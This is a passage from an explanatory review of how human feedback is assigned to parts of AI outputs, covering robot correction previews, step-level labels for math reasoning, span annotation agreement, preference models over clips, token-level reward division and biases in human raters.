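A method with a more detailed preview avoids this by storing the plan. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues give the operator of a real robot arm a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the workspace. The robot plans 30 actions at a time and carries out 20 a second, so the operator sees at most 1.5 seconds ahead. It makes a new plan every half second, even while the operator is in control. The method pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same state, and trains the robot to prefer those actions.

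Both halves of a pair start from the same state, so the system doesn't have to search the past for a fault. But it counts a plan as rejected if the operator stays in control, and as accepted only if it is on display when they let go. An operator who holds on just to finish a movement may therefore be recorded as rejecting good plans. The pairs also begin with plans made after the takeover, so they generally leave out the plan that prompted it.

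The researchers tested four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. These are the average success rates after training on five episodes of corrections, with 25 test runs per task:

| Training method | No preview | Preview | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer corrections to rejected plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Previews made little difference when the robot only copied the corrections, and success at folding the towel fell from 48 to 40 percent. They helped much more when the robot also learned from rejected plans. But copying a mixture of corrections from two episodes with previews and three without worked almost as well, while the same mixture nearly ruined the method that also learned from rejected plans. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to better-timed takeovers. The experiments measured whether the robot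 succeeded, not whether the system had identified what the operator objected to.

Previews did reduce one side effect of late takeovers. Without them, many corrections began after an error, and the robot learned recovery movements that it later made when nothing was wrong. Jiang and colleagues report about a tenth as many of these unnecessary movements after training with previews.

For the delivery robot, a preview of the same length could show the wrong turn 8.5 seconds into the run at the earliest. A supervisor who needs a second to judge the plan would then have half a second to prevent the turn, and some supervisors might still choose to wait. The preview would help more with attribution if the log saved the displayed plan with each takeover and the supervisor could mark the part they objected to.

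## Marking mistakes in steps and words of finished text

People who check finished text can mark the part they object to, so their reaction time doesn't matter. But they can still mark a consequence of a mistake instead of the mistake itself.

Suppose a language model has to find the length of a rectangle. The length is 12 cm less than five times the width, and also 6 cm more than twice the width. The model writes:

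1. Call the width *w*. The length is 5*w* − 12 and also 2*w* + 6.
2. So 5*w* − 12 = 2*w* + 6.
3. Collecting terms gives 3*w* = 6 − 12.
4. So 3*w* = −6.
5. The width is −2 cm.
6. The length is 2 × (−2) + 6 = 2 cm.

Step 3 has a sign error. It should read 6 + 12, which gives a width of 6 cm and a length of 18 cm. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from step 3, but a reader in a hurry will probably first object at step 5, because no rectangle has a negative width. The place of the mark changes what a reward model learns:

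| Steps marked "bad" | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| Step 3 | Moving a term across the equals sign without changing its sign is wrong |
| Step 5 | The sign error is fine, but stating a negative width is wrong |
| Steps 3 to 6 | The sign error is wrong, and so is everything that follows it |

Marking step 5 is somewhat useful, because a negative width is a good sign of a mistake. But if the second length had been 2*w* + 18, the same mistake would have given a width of 2 cm, and a reward model that had learned to detect absurd results would have missed it.

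In the third labeling, the labels on steps 4 to 6 are right if the reward model should assess whether everything so far is correct, but wrong if it should assess whether each step follows from the previous ones.

### How people label steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known collection of human labels for individual reasoning steps. It covers about 75,000 model-written solutions to math problems. Labelers rated steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for about 95 percent of the data they stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there kept labeling costs down and simplified the comparison with reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right.

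The stopping rule makes a late mark more harmful. A labeler who first objects at step 5 has already approved step 3, so the data contain two false labels, one approving the sign error and one rejecting a correct division. To limit such mistakes, Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who agreed with the researchers' own labels on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. They kept testing labelers during the project and removed those whose quality dropped too much.

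Marking a mistake a few steps late does little damage when a system only has to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If a six-step solution goes wrong at step 3, and the reward model gives 0.95 to steps like those the labeler approved and 0.05 to the rejected one, the finished solution scores 0.95⁵ × 0.05, or about 0.04, whichever step the labeler marked. But after only four steps, the score is 0.04 if the labeler marked step 3 and 0.81 if they marked step 5, so a system that drops bad solutions early would keep this one if the mark was late.

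A reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems and clearly beat one trained on final answers. This is good evidence that step labels help, but it doesn't show that labelers marked the exact step where a solution went wrong, because the test only measured whether the model picked a correct finished solution.

### Steps after the first mistake

Datasets use at least four rules for the steps after a first mistake. The table applies each rule to the sign-error example, with an added seventh step where the model detects the negative width and corrects the sign.

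| Rule | Step 3 | Steps 4 to 6 | Step 7 (correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first mistake | Bad | No label | No label |
| Mark only steps with a mistake of their own | Bad | Good | Good |
| Also mark steps that rely on an earlier mistake | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Mark everything from the first mistake on | Bad | Bad | Bad |

*VersaPRM* (2025) follows the first rule and discards all later steps. *BioPRM* (2026) is close to the second rule, since an early error in a laboratory protocol doesn't automatically make later steps wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) marks steps that build on an earlier error with the error type of the root cause, but counts a step that retracts the error as correct. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a reward model trained with every later step marked as bad. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does much the same, but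 defines each label as a verdict on the whole solution up to that point.

That definition makes the fourth rule consistent. Without it, an evaluator following the rule would penalize the model for correcting itself, just as an evaluator who presses the key late penalizes the delivery robot for turning back.

Stopping at the first mistake avoids the problem but leaves fewer labels on late steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step is equally likely to contain an error, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 10 percent chance of error per step, only 39 percent of long solutions would have a label at step 10.

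### Agreement on the first mistake

People agree on whether a solution contains a mistake much more often than on which step contains it. In a pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six people checked 18 model-written physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step and 64 percent to within one step. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and later drops it.

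For the main study, physicists labeled 174 solutions, and two language models separately labeled the same solutions through a debate. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79 percent of cases. When both named a step, they named the same one 51 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent expected by chance.

Yeadon and colleagues asked for the first false step rather than the one most responsible for the final answer, because judging responsibility is less reliable. In the rectangle problem, step 3 is both. But of the 24 physics solutions that reached the right answer despite a mistake, only two had a serious flaw in the argument supporting that answer. The others had mistakes in side remarks, in ideas the model dropped or repaired, or in calculations that didn't affect the result. A first-error label can therefore be accurate without identifying why a solution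 succeeded or failed.

For math problems, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level training. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous:

| Source of problems | Solutions with a mistake | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
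| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The gap between the columns exists partly because experts reviewing a flawed solution had to name the same step to agree, while those reviewing a correct one only had to find no mistakes. The table also leaves out the roughly 30 percent of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three experts agreed. When those are included, the first three experts all agreed on only about 46 percent of solutions.

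*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement on science and logic problems. About 15 percent of the solutions were discarded. The three annotators were unanimous on 76.4 percent of those kept, although the figures for the nine subjects average about 81 percent. But these aren't independent judgments, because annotators who disagreed saw each other's reasons and could change their minds over two rounds.

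Knowing the right answer may also affect where people place a mark. PRM800K's labelers saw the final answers, and ProcessBench's experts saw full reference solutions. Someone who knows that the rectangle is 18 cm long might work backwards from the wrong result and stop at step 5.

Yeadon and colleagues tested how a known answer affects eight language models. With one, the models located 38 percent of errors exactly, up from 26 percent without it. But of the errors they flagged, the share marked too late rose from 34 to 42 percent, while the share marked too early fell from 24 to 13 percent. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people.

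### Automatic step labels

Human step labels are expensive, so many training sets now use automatic ones. In the *Monte Carlo* method, a language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if enough continuations reach the right answer. Under the rule that *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) describes as standard, one success is enough. If each continuation succeeds with probability *r* and there are *N* of them, then

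P(step counts as good) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

Suppose one continuation in ten reaches a negative width and then fixes the sign error. Under this rule, the error has a 57 percent chance of counting as good with 8 continuations and a 97 percent chance with 32, so collecting more continuations makes the label worse. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) identifies such repairs as a source of false positive labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find self-corrections in the continuations and reverse the labels where needed.

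*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, on a language model's judgments and on the human labels in PRM800K. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels was best at choosing among eight finished solutions, and the model trained on human labels was worst. Yet according to the paper, Monte Carlo labels limit a model's ability to identify wrong steps. A test on finished solutions can thus favor a reward model that is worse at finding mistakes.

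Language models can also label steps directly. In *PRO-Step* (2026), people who checked such labels agreed with 84 percent of them. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), two models scored 67 and 73 percent on a check that also required the model's stated reason to be sound. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people agreed with 404 of 450 Monte Carlo labels.

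Figures like these don't measure how well a labeler locates mistakes. If only step 3 of the rectangle solution is bad, a labeler who approves everything labels five of the six steps correctly, or 83 percent. A labeler who notices that something is wrong but marks step 5 instead labels only four correctly.

Formal proof checkers can also supply labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and marks the steps that fail. A checker should reject the sign error at step 3, however harmless it looks. But the label also depends on the translation. In one example the mathematics was sound, but the Lean version used a library result in a form the checker didn't accept, so the step was marked wrong.

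The resulting verifier often flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's experts did, and did so more often as training went on. The paper suggests, but does not test, that this is because its labels count any unjustified step as a mistake, while the experts counted a missing justification only if it affected the solution's validity. If this explanation is right, many apparent errors in locating mistakes reflect different standards for what counts as a mistake.

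### Agreement on marked spans

Steps have fixed boundaries, but a person marking a span has to decide where the mark begins and ends as well as whether to mark anything. Suppose a text gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening. One reader marks "1932" and another marks "opened in 1932". They agree about the error, but the first reader marked only 4 of the 14 characters the second reader marked.

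Researchers often summarize such overlap with an *F1 score*, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for marks with nothing in common. For two readers, it equals twice the amount they both marked divided by the sum of the amounts each marked. The example scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 14), or 0.44, when overlap is counted in characters, but 1 when any overlap between two spans counts as a match.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had two people mark the mistakes in each of 300 model-written answers. The two rarely agreed on exactly where a mistake began and ended. But for 83 percent of sub-sentences, they agreed on whether there was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material, and for 92 percent of sentences, they agreed on whether there was a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on sub-sentences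 and sentences instead of the exact spans.

Professional annotators of machine translation agree much less. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared human annotations from two years of WMT, an annual translation competition:

| What two people agree on (F1) | WMT 2023 | WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spans that touch | 0.51 | 0.45 |
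| Characters inside spans | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Texts with no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Annotators mostly disagree about which errors to mark at all. If they had found the same errors and only drawn the boundaries differently, the first row would be close to 1. They didn't even agree well on which texts were free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the very low 2023 score to long texts, in which someone can nearly always find a minor flaw. Agreement that "an error exists" therefore depends heavily on the length of the text, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' percentages for single sentences.

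F1 for spans also leaves out texts that neither reader marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate score for texts in which at least one reader marks nothing, equal to 1/(1 + the number of spans the other reader marked). The score is 1 if neither reader marks anything and 0.25 if one marks nothing and the other marks three spans.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from overlooked errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had expert translators review their own earlier marks without telling them whose they were. The translators kept 81 to 83 percent of the marks unchanged, but added new ones equal to 30 to 41 percent of the original number. Riley and colleagues also planted false marks on text that no one had faulted, and reviewers left 13 percent of these unchanged in one language pair and 25 percent in the other.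 A review therefore catches missed errors but lets some false marks through, presumably including some from automatic labelers.

Different procedures can also produce very different numbers of marks. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure whose annotators found 90 percent of the errors in the official WMT annotations, while the official annotations included only 21 percent of the errors those annotators found. If matching errors pair up one to one, the new procedure found about four times as many. A training method that used the official annotations and treated unmarked text as good would have treated most of the additional errors as good text.

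### Where readers notice a problem

A mark could also be a few words late because of how people read. In *self-paced reading* experiments, people press a button to see each new word or phrase, and slow presses indicate difficulty. The slowdown often comes after the word that caused it, an effect called *spillover*. In *Semantic and Syntactic Interference in Sentence Comprehension*, two kinds of interference with understanding a verb had statistically significant effects on reading time in the region after the verb, but not at the verb itself. *Processing at Phrase Boundaries During Self-Paced Reading* found that faster readers showed more spillover, probably because they pressed for the next word before they had finished processing the current one.

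Button pressing doesn't fully explain spillover, because Findelsberger, Hutzler and Hawelka (2019), in *Spill the load*, also found it in two eye-movement experiments, where people could read normally. The effect seems to have a short range. The spillover analyses in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* considered one previous word for eye movements and two for self-paced reading.

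Evaluators who marked the word where they felt the difficulty would probably mark a word or two late. That could matter for token labels, but it would rarely move a mark to another sentence or step.

Readers can also look back. *Predictability effects during reading comprehension* notes that self-paced reading doesn't allow this. *Cognitive processing of semantic mismatch in Chinese reading* gives some indication of how much readers do it. When a phrase didn't make sense in a highly predictable context, readers spent an average of 47 milliseconds longer on the next word. About half of the extra time came during their first look at the word and the rest when they returned to it.

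These experiments measured reading time and didn't have anyone mark mistakes, so they can't show whether looking back leads people to the right word. Looking back would probably help with a wrong date, which is close to where the reader stumbles. The sign error is harder to find because step 3 reads smoothly, so a reader who stumbles at step 5 has to redo the algebra.

### Spreading a span label over its tokens

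The simplest way to train on a marked span is to count every token in it as bad, but the marks may not show which token was at fault. Suppose an answer says that a conference took place in San Francisco, and a reader marks both words. If the right city was Chicago, the mistake was "San", and "Francisco" was almost certain to follow. If the right city was San Diego, "San" was correct and the mistake was "Francisco".

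The sign-error problem also occurs at the scale of two words. In the Chicago case, penalizing "Francisco" teaches the model to avoid the most natural word after "San".

Wu and colleagues count a whole sub-sentence as faulty, rather than individual tokens, if any marked span overlaps it, although they ignore spans of irrelevant or repetitive text shorter than five words. During training, the reward model's score for each sub-sentence or sentence goes on its last token, and the learning algorithm passes it back to earlier tokens. In their question-answering experiments, the score shrinks by 5 percent with each token it is passed back. If nothing else distinguished the tokens, one 10 places before the last would receive 60 percent as much blame as the last token, and one 30 places before it 21 percent. The blame would then extend well beyond the sentence the reader had marked.

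A second model, which predicts future reward after each token, can narrow this down. Suppose the language model gets a certain date wrong one time in ten, and a wrong date lowers the reward by 1 point. The predicted reward is −0.1 before the date and −1 after a wrong one, so the wrong date accounts for a loss of 0.9. The tokens after it are not penalized, because the prediction already includes the penalty. Earlier tokens still receive a share of the loss, but they also receive a share of the 0.1 gain from each of the nine correct dates in ten, so these shares cancel out on average. Training can therefore find the faulty token within a broad mark, but only with many similar cases and accurate predictions.

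Wu and colleagues also tested localized rewards on toxic language, scoring each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. The model trained this way had a toxicity score of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a model trained with one score for the whole text. This supports giving rewards where a problem arises, but the scores came from an automatic classifier, so the result doesn't show how well human marks would work.

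### Errors without a single location

The mark belonged on step 3, because changing the sign there would repair the solution. Some errors have no single place where a mark belongs. If a translation addresses the same person formally in one paragraph and informally in another, changing either paragraph would fix the inconsistency. If an answer leaves out something important, there is no text to mark.

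Wu and colleagues let annotators record missing information only for the answer as a whole, though annotators could also mark the source sentence that the answer should have used. Two annotators agreed 85 percent of the time on whether an answer was complete. In the WMT 2025 data, where annotators flagged missing text alongside other errors, agreement was only 0.20.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the spans raters mark reflect inconsistency in a translation. They built English-to-Korean translations by mixing segments from different systems, so that vocabulary and levels of politeness could change between segments. Raters who saw a mixed passage beside one from a single system correctly identified which was the work of one translator in 87.3 percent of trials.

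Ten professional translators then marked errors in both kinds of document. They marked an average of 2.37 errors per segment in the mixed documents and 2.31 in the consistent ones, and didn't place more marks near the joins. Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators notice the inconsistency but have nowhere to record it. That may be right, but some of the translators may not have noticed it, since they weren't prompted to look for a single translator as the raters in the first test were.

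People can agree on a fault that affects a whole text if the instructions specify how to record it. About 60 percent of the WMT 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions were to score such a translation as zero and mark it with a single span. Almaghout and colleagues found agreement above 0.90 for this language pair, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The span here only records the verdict, and a training method that treated it as the location of the error would penalize every word of an otherwise accurate translation.

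## One rating for a whole answer or clip

A marked span at least shows roughly which part of an answer the evaluator was reacting to. A person who chooses between two clips or two answers records only the choice, so the training method has to infer which parts of the winner to credit and which parts of the loser to blame.

### Adding up rewards across a clip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on such choices. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually answered within three to five seconds. The method assumes that every step has a hidden reward *r* and that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total *R* = Σ *r*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *o*ₜ is what the agent observed at step *t* and *a*ₜ is what it did:

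P(clip 1 preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

The formula has the same form as the one Zhu and colleagues use to compare stretches of driving, and training fits it to the choices in the same way. A step counts the same wherever it falls in the clip. Christiano and colleagues note that this could be read as an assumption that people don't care when things happen.

Suppose an evaluator compares two one-second clips of the delivery robot. In clip A, the robot drives briskly to the junction and starts to turn the wrong way in the last step. In clip B, it waits for someone to pass and then moves off. The evaluator values the steps as follows:

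| Clip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum | Worst | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −3 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

According to the formula, the evaluator should choose A 98 percent of the time, but someone who judges by the worst moment or by the ending will choose B. If the reward model stores a separate value for each step and starts from zero, learning from this choice lowers the value of every step in A and raises the value of every step in B, all by the same amount. Four of the five lowered steps are good driving, and four of the five raised steps are standing still.

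More comparisons can correct some of this, as in Zhu and colleagues' method. The reward model can even reproduce the choice by assigning the wrong turn a value below −7, which brings A's total below B's. But two wrong turns in a clip would then count as twice as bad as one, while someone who judges by the worst moment would consider two no worse than one.

Evaluators' preference for clips that end well partly averages out if the software cuts clips at arbitrary points, since most behavior will then fall at the end of some clips and the start of others. It averages out less for behavior that comes in a fixed order. If the robot always recovers within a second of a wrong turn, many clips that contain the turn will end well, and the turn will get some of the credit for the recovery.

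Christiano and colleagues also allow a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. If the model already had the evaluator's true values, this allowance would cut the update caused by the surprising choice to about a quarter of its size. The smaller update does less harm, but the allowance treats a deliberate judgment as a random answer.

A short clip contains fewer steps that the evaluator could be reacting to. In these experiments, however, longer clips were more helpful per clip, though less helpful per frame, and people needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip.

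### Peaks, endings and duration

According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 test by Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman in which viewers moved a slider to show how they felt during short film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. The most extreme slider value and the final one best predicted the overall rating. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that overall ratings were similar when viewers had not used a slider, so the slider probably didn't create the effect.

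*Duration neglect* means that the length of an experience has little influence on how people judge it. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* recounts an experiment in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

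People's overall ratings also reflect moments other than the peak and the end. *Mental effort and discomfort* had people rate their effort and discomfort during a demanding task and again afterwards. The average, the peak and the end each helped to predict the later ratings, while the total did not. For clips of equal length, the average and the total always favor the same clip, so duration neglect can't bias comparisons between them. It could bias comparisons in which one answer or robot run is much longer than the other.

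The rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens somewhat between three and seven weeks after the event. In surveys of ordinary days in three countries, people's average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated a day, and endings hardly mattered. The time limit doesn't matter for someone who rates a clip seconds after watching it. Emotional intensity matters more, because watching a robot in a corridor is closer to an ordinary day than to holding a hand in cold water.

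These experiments also asked people about their own feelings, whereas an evaluator judges what an agent did. Replays could weaken the effect further. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) looped the videos and set no time limit so that people could review every part, to try to reduce the bias towards endings.

### Tests on clips of agents

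*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested the summed-reward assumption. The researchers taught online workers a game in which a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses one or two points per move. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the true sum for every clip. They analyzed 1,812 choices by 50 people.

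Their alternative model uses *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. If chance plays no part in the game and *V* is the best total obtainable from a given state onward,

regret = *V*(start) − (sum of rewards + *V*(end))

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip can have the higher sum of rewards because the sum leaves out the coming crash, which regret includes through *V*(end).

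Regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did, but neither predicted them well. The reported losses correspond to a typical probability of 57 percent for a person's actual choice under regret and 54 percent under the sum, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in sums, people tended to favor the clip whose situation improved more from start to end.

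This result doesn't show that people give some moments more weight than others, because regret is also an equally weighted sum, in this case of how far each move falls short of the best available one. Regret also offers another explanation for an apparent preference for good endings. The evaluator might reject clip A because the robot is about to drive down the wrong corridor, in which case part of the target behavior comes after the clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) also accounts for the future, by adding the value of the clip's last state to the sum.

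How people combine moments may also depend on the interface. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people either the sum or the regret beside each clip. People's choices moved towards the displayed quantity, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to use one of the quantities also shifted their choices within the same game, but in a different game only those trained on the sum shifted significantly. A designer can therefore sometimes bring evaluators closer to the method's assumption instead of changing the method.

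Unequal weights are the main idea in *Preference Transformer*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023). Their model replaces the plain sum with Σ *w*ₜ*r*ₜ. The reward *r*ₜ can depend on everything up to step *t*, and the weight *w*ₜ on the entire clip. They compared it with a plain sum and with a different neural network that remembers earlier steps but weights all steps equally. These are the average scores of agents trained on human choices:

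| Tasks | Plain sum | Memory, equal weights | Memory, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The new model's gain in the maze is large, but better training alone doesn't prove that people weight moments unequally, because the model also did well when a program made the choices by adding up the task's rewards. On some easy tasks, the two simpler models did worse with human choices than with the program's choices. This is better evidence, because it suggests that people weren't just adding up the task's rewards. Kim and colleagues made the human choices themselves, so other evaluators might differ.

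In their example plots, the weights rise sharply when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over. The evaluators may have been reacting to these moments, but the plots alone can't confirm it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) also allows for earlier steps affecting how a person judges later ones.

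*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) proposes that a robot's behavior seems to get better up to some moment and then worse until the person takes over, and its method estimates when that peak occurred. The peak-end rule supports this only loosely, because it concerns how people remember an experience and doesn't predict that approval rises before it falls.

### Dividing one score among tokens

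A reward model for text usually gives one score to a complete answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide that score using the reward model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to a calculation inside the network. They take the weights from the last layer at the point where the model produces its score *R*. If token *i* has weight α*ᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, its reward is

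*r*ᵢ = α*ᵢR*

They compared this with giving the whole score at the end of the answer and with dividing it equally among the tokens. The average scores during training were:

| Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention shares did best on all three tasks, which supports the claim that dividing the score improves training. But in dialogue, equal shares gave 86 percent of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered, so much of the benefit there seems to come from giving the language model frequent rewards instead of a single one at the end.

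Chan and colleagues also prove that the best possible language model under the divided reward is still the best under the original score. The shares of a complete answer add up to its original score, so the ranking of complete answers stays the same. Random shares with the same total would also preserve the ranking, so the proof doesn't show whether the right tokens get the credit.

The training results don't test whether attention recovers what the evaluator reacted to. Attention shows which tokens the reward model used, but the model may have learned to predict a person's choices from features other than the ones the person noticed. Attention weights are also never negative, so if an answer scores +3 and a wrong date has 10 percent of the attention, the date receives a reward of +0.3 rather than a penalty.

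*RED* (2024) avoids the problem with signs by giving each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. Suppose the score is 0 before the answer begins, 0.4 after "The bridge opened", −0.6 after "in 1932" and −0.1 after "and carries trains". The three phrases receive +0.4, −1.0 and +0.5, so only the date is penalized. With attention shares, all three phrases would split a penalty of 0.1. But the reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable. A sentence can also seem wrong until its last word is added.

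Two methods from 2026 use other weights. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides the reward for a reasoning step according to how strongly each token influences the reward model's output. The most influential tokens in a bad step receive the largest penalties. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles several rewards at once and gives each token a weight of

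(1 − β) + β × (the token's relevance / average relevance)

With β = 0.5, a token three times as relevant as average gets a weight of 2, and an irrelevant one still gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the total credit doesn't change.

To test whether any of these methods identifies what the evaluator reacted to, researchers could ask people for an overall rating, have them mark what decided it, and compare the marks with the tokens that received the most credit. Giving every token equal credit would be a useful baseline. The marks would be imperfect evidence, since people may not know what decided their rating.

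### Eye-tracking during comparisons

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices, each between two AI-generated images. The participants divided their gaze about equally until roughly the last second, then shifted towards the image they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80 percent of the time.

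Over a whole trial, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13. Where they looked last predicted the choice 76 percent of the time. But a training method already has the choice as data. To find the target, it also needs data on which part of the image mattered, and Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't analyze regions within images. They found that people switched between the images more often when they were unsure, which could help identify choices that deserve less weight.

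When people evaluate text, eye tracking can show which words they are looking at. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 24 people as they evaluated chatbot answers and found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred ones. People's reading was more closely related to the attention of several language models in preferred answers, so model attention may be a poorer guide to what people read in the answers they reject. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a system that records the character under a person's gaze and mouse pointer about every 0.1 seconds while they read one answer or compare two.

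Such records can help rule out targets. If an evaluator never looked at the last paragraph, a mistake there is unlikely to have caused a low rating. A long look is harder to interpret, because people may linger on a sentence that is wrong, difficult or especially good. The reader of the rectangle solution might stare at the negative width in step 5 while working out that the sign error was in step 3.

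### Position and length

Some influences on a choice are not in the output. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Position does not always have this effect. In a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, participants chose the left image 50.1 percent of the time.

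The order in which people see things may also affect their ratings. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people gave the first robot they saw an average rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. The ratings varied so much between people that this difference is only suggestive.

Length can also influence a reward model. Wu trained reward models on a standard set of human choices and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. After Wu reversed a random 30 percent of the choices, the correlation rose to 0.29, so the model relied more on length when the choices contained less information. These correlations don't measure how much human raters care about length. But when length does affect a score, dividing the score among tokens attributes a property of the whole answer to particular tokens.

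### Reasons for choices nobody made

Evaluators' explanations of their choices may not reliably show which behavior they were reacting to, because people often defend a choice they didn't make, an effect called *choice blindness*. Wu tested for this with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one the worker had selected and asked for a justification. Workers could no longer see the two answers side by side.

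The workers objected in only 18 of the 200 cases, or 9 percent. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". When shown the other answer, the worker praised its "specific and accurate information", although that answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

The justifications were more mixed than the low detection rate suggests:

| What the worker wrote | Share of cases |
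|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only general praise | 35.5% |

In 62 percent of the 111 undetected cases where workers gave specific reasons, those reasons still matched the original choice. Many workers apparently remembered something about their original preference, even though they didn't object to the swap. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks.

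The experiment shows that a fluent, specific reason isn't enough to establish what someone reacted to. More than a third of the justifications were also too vague to link to any part of the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that 91 percent of ordinary choices are unreliable, since training data normally record the answer a person actually selected.

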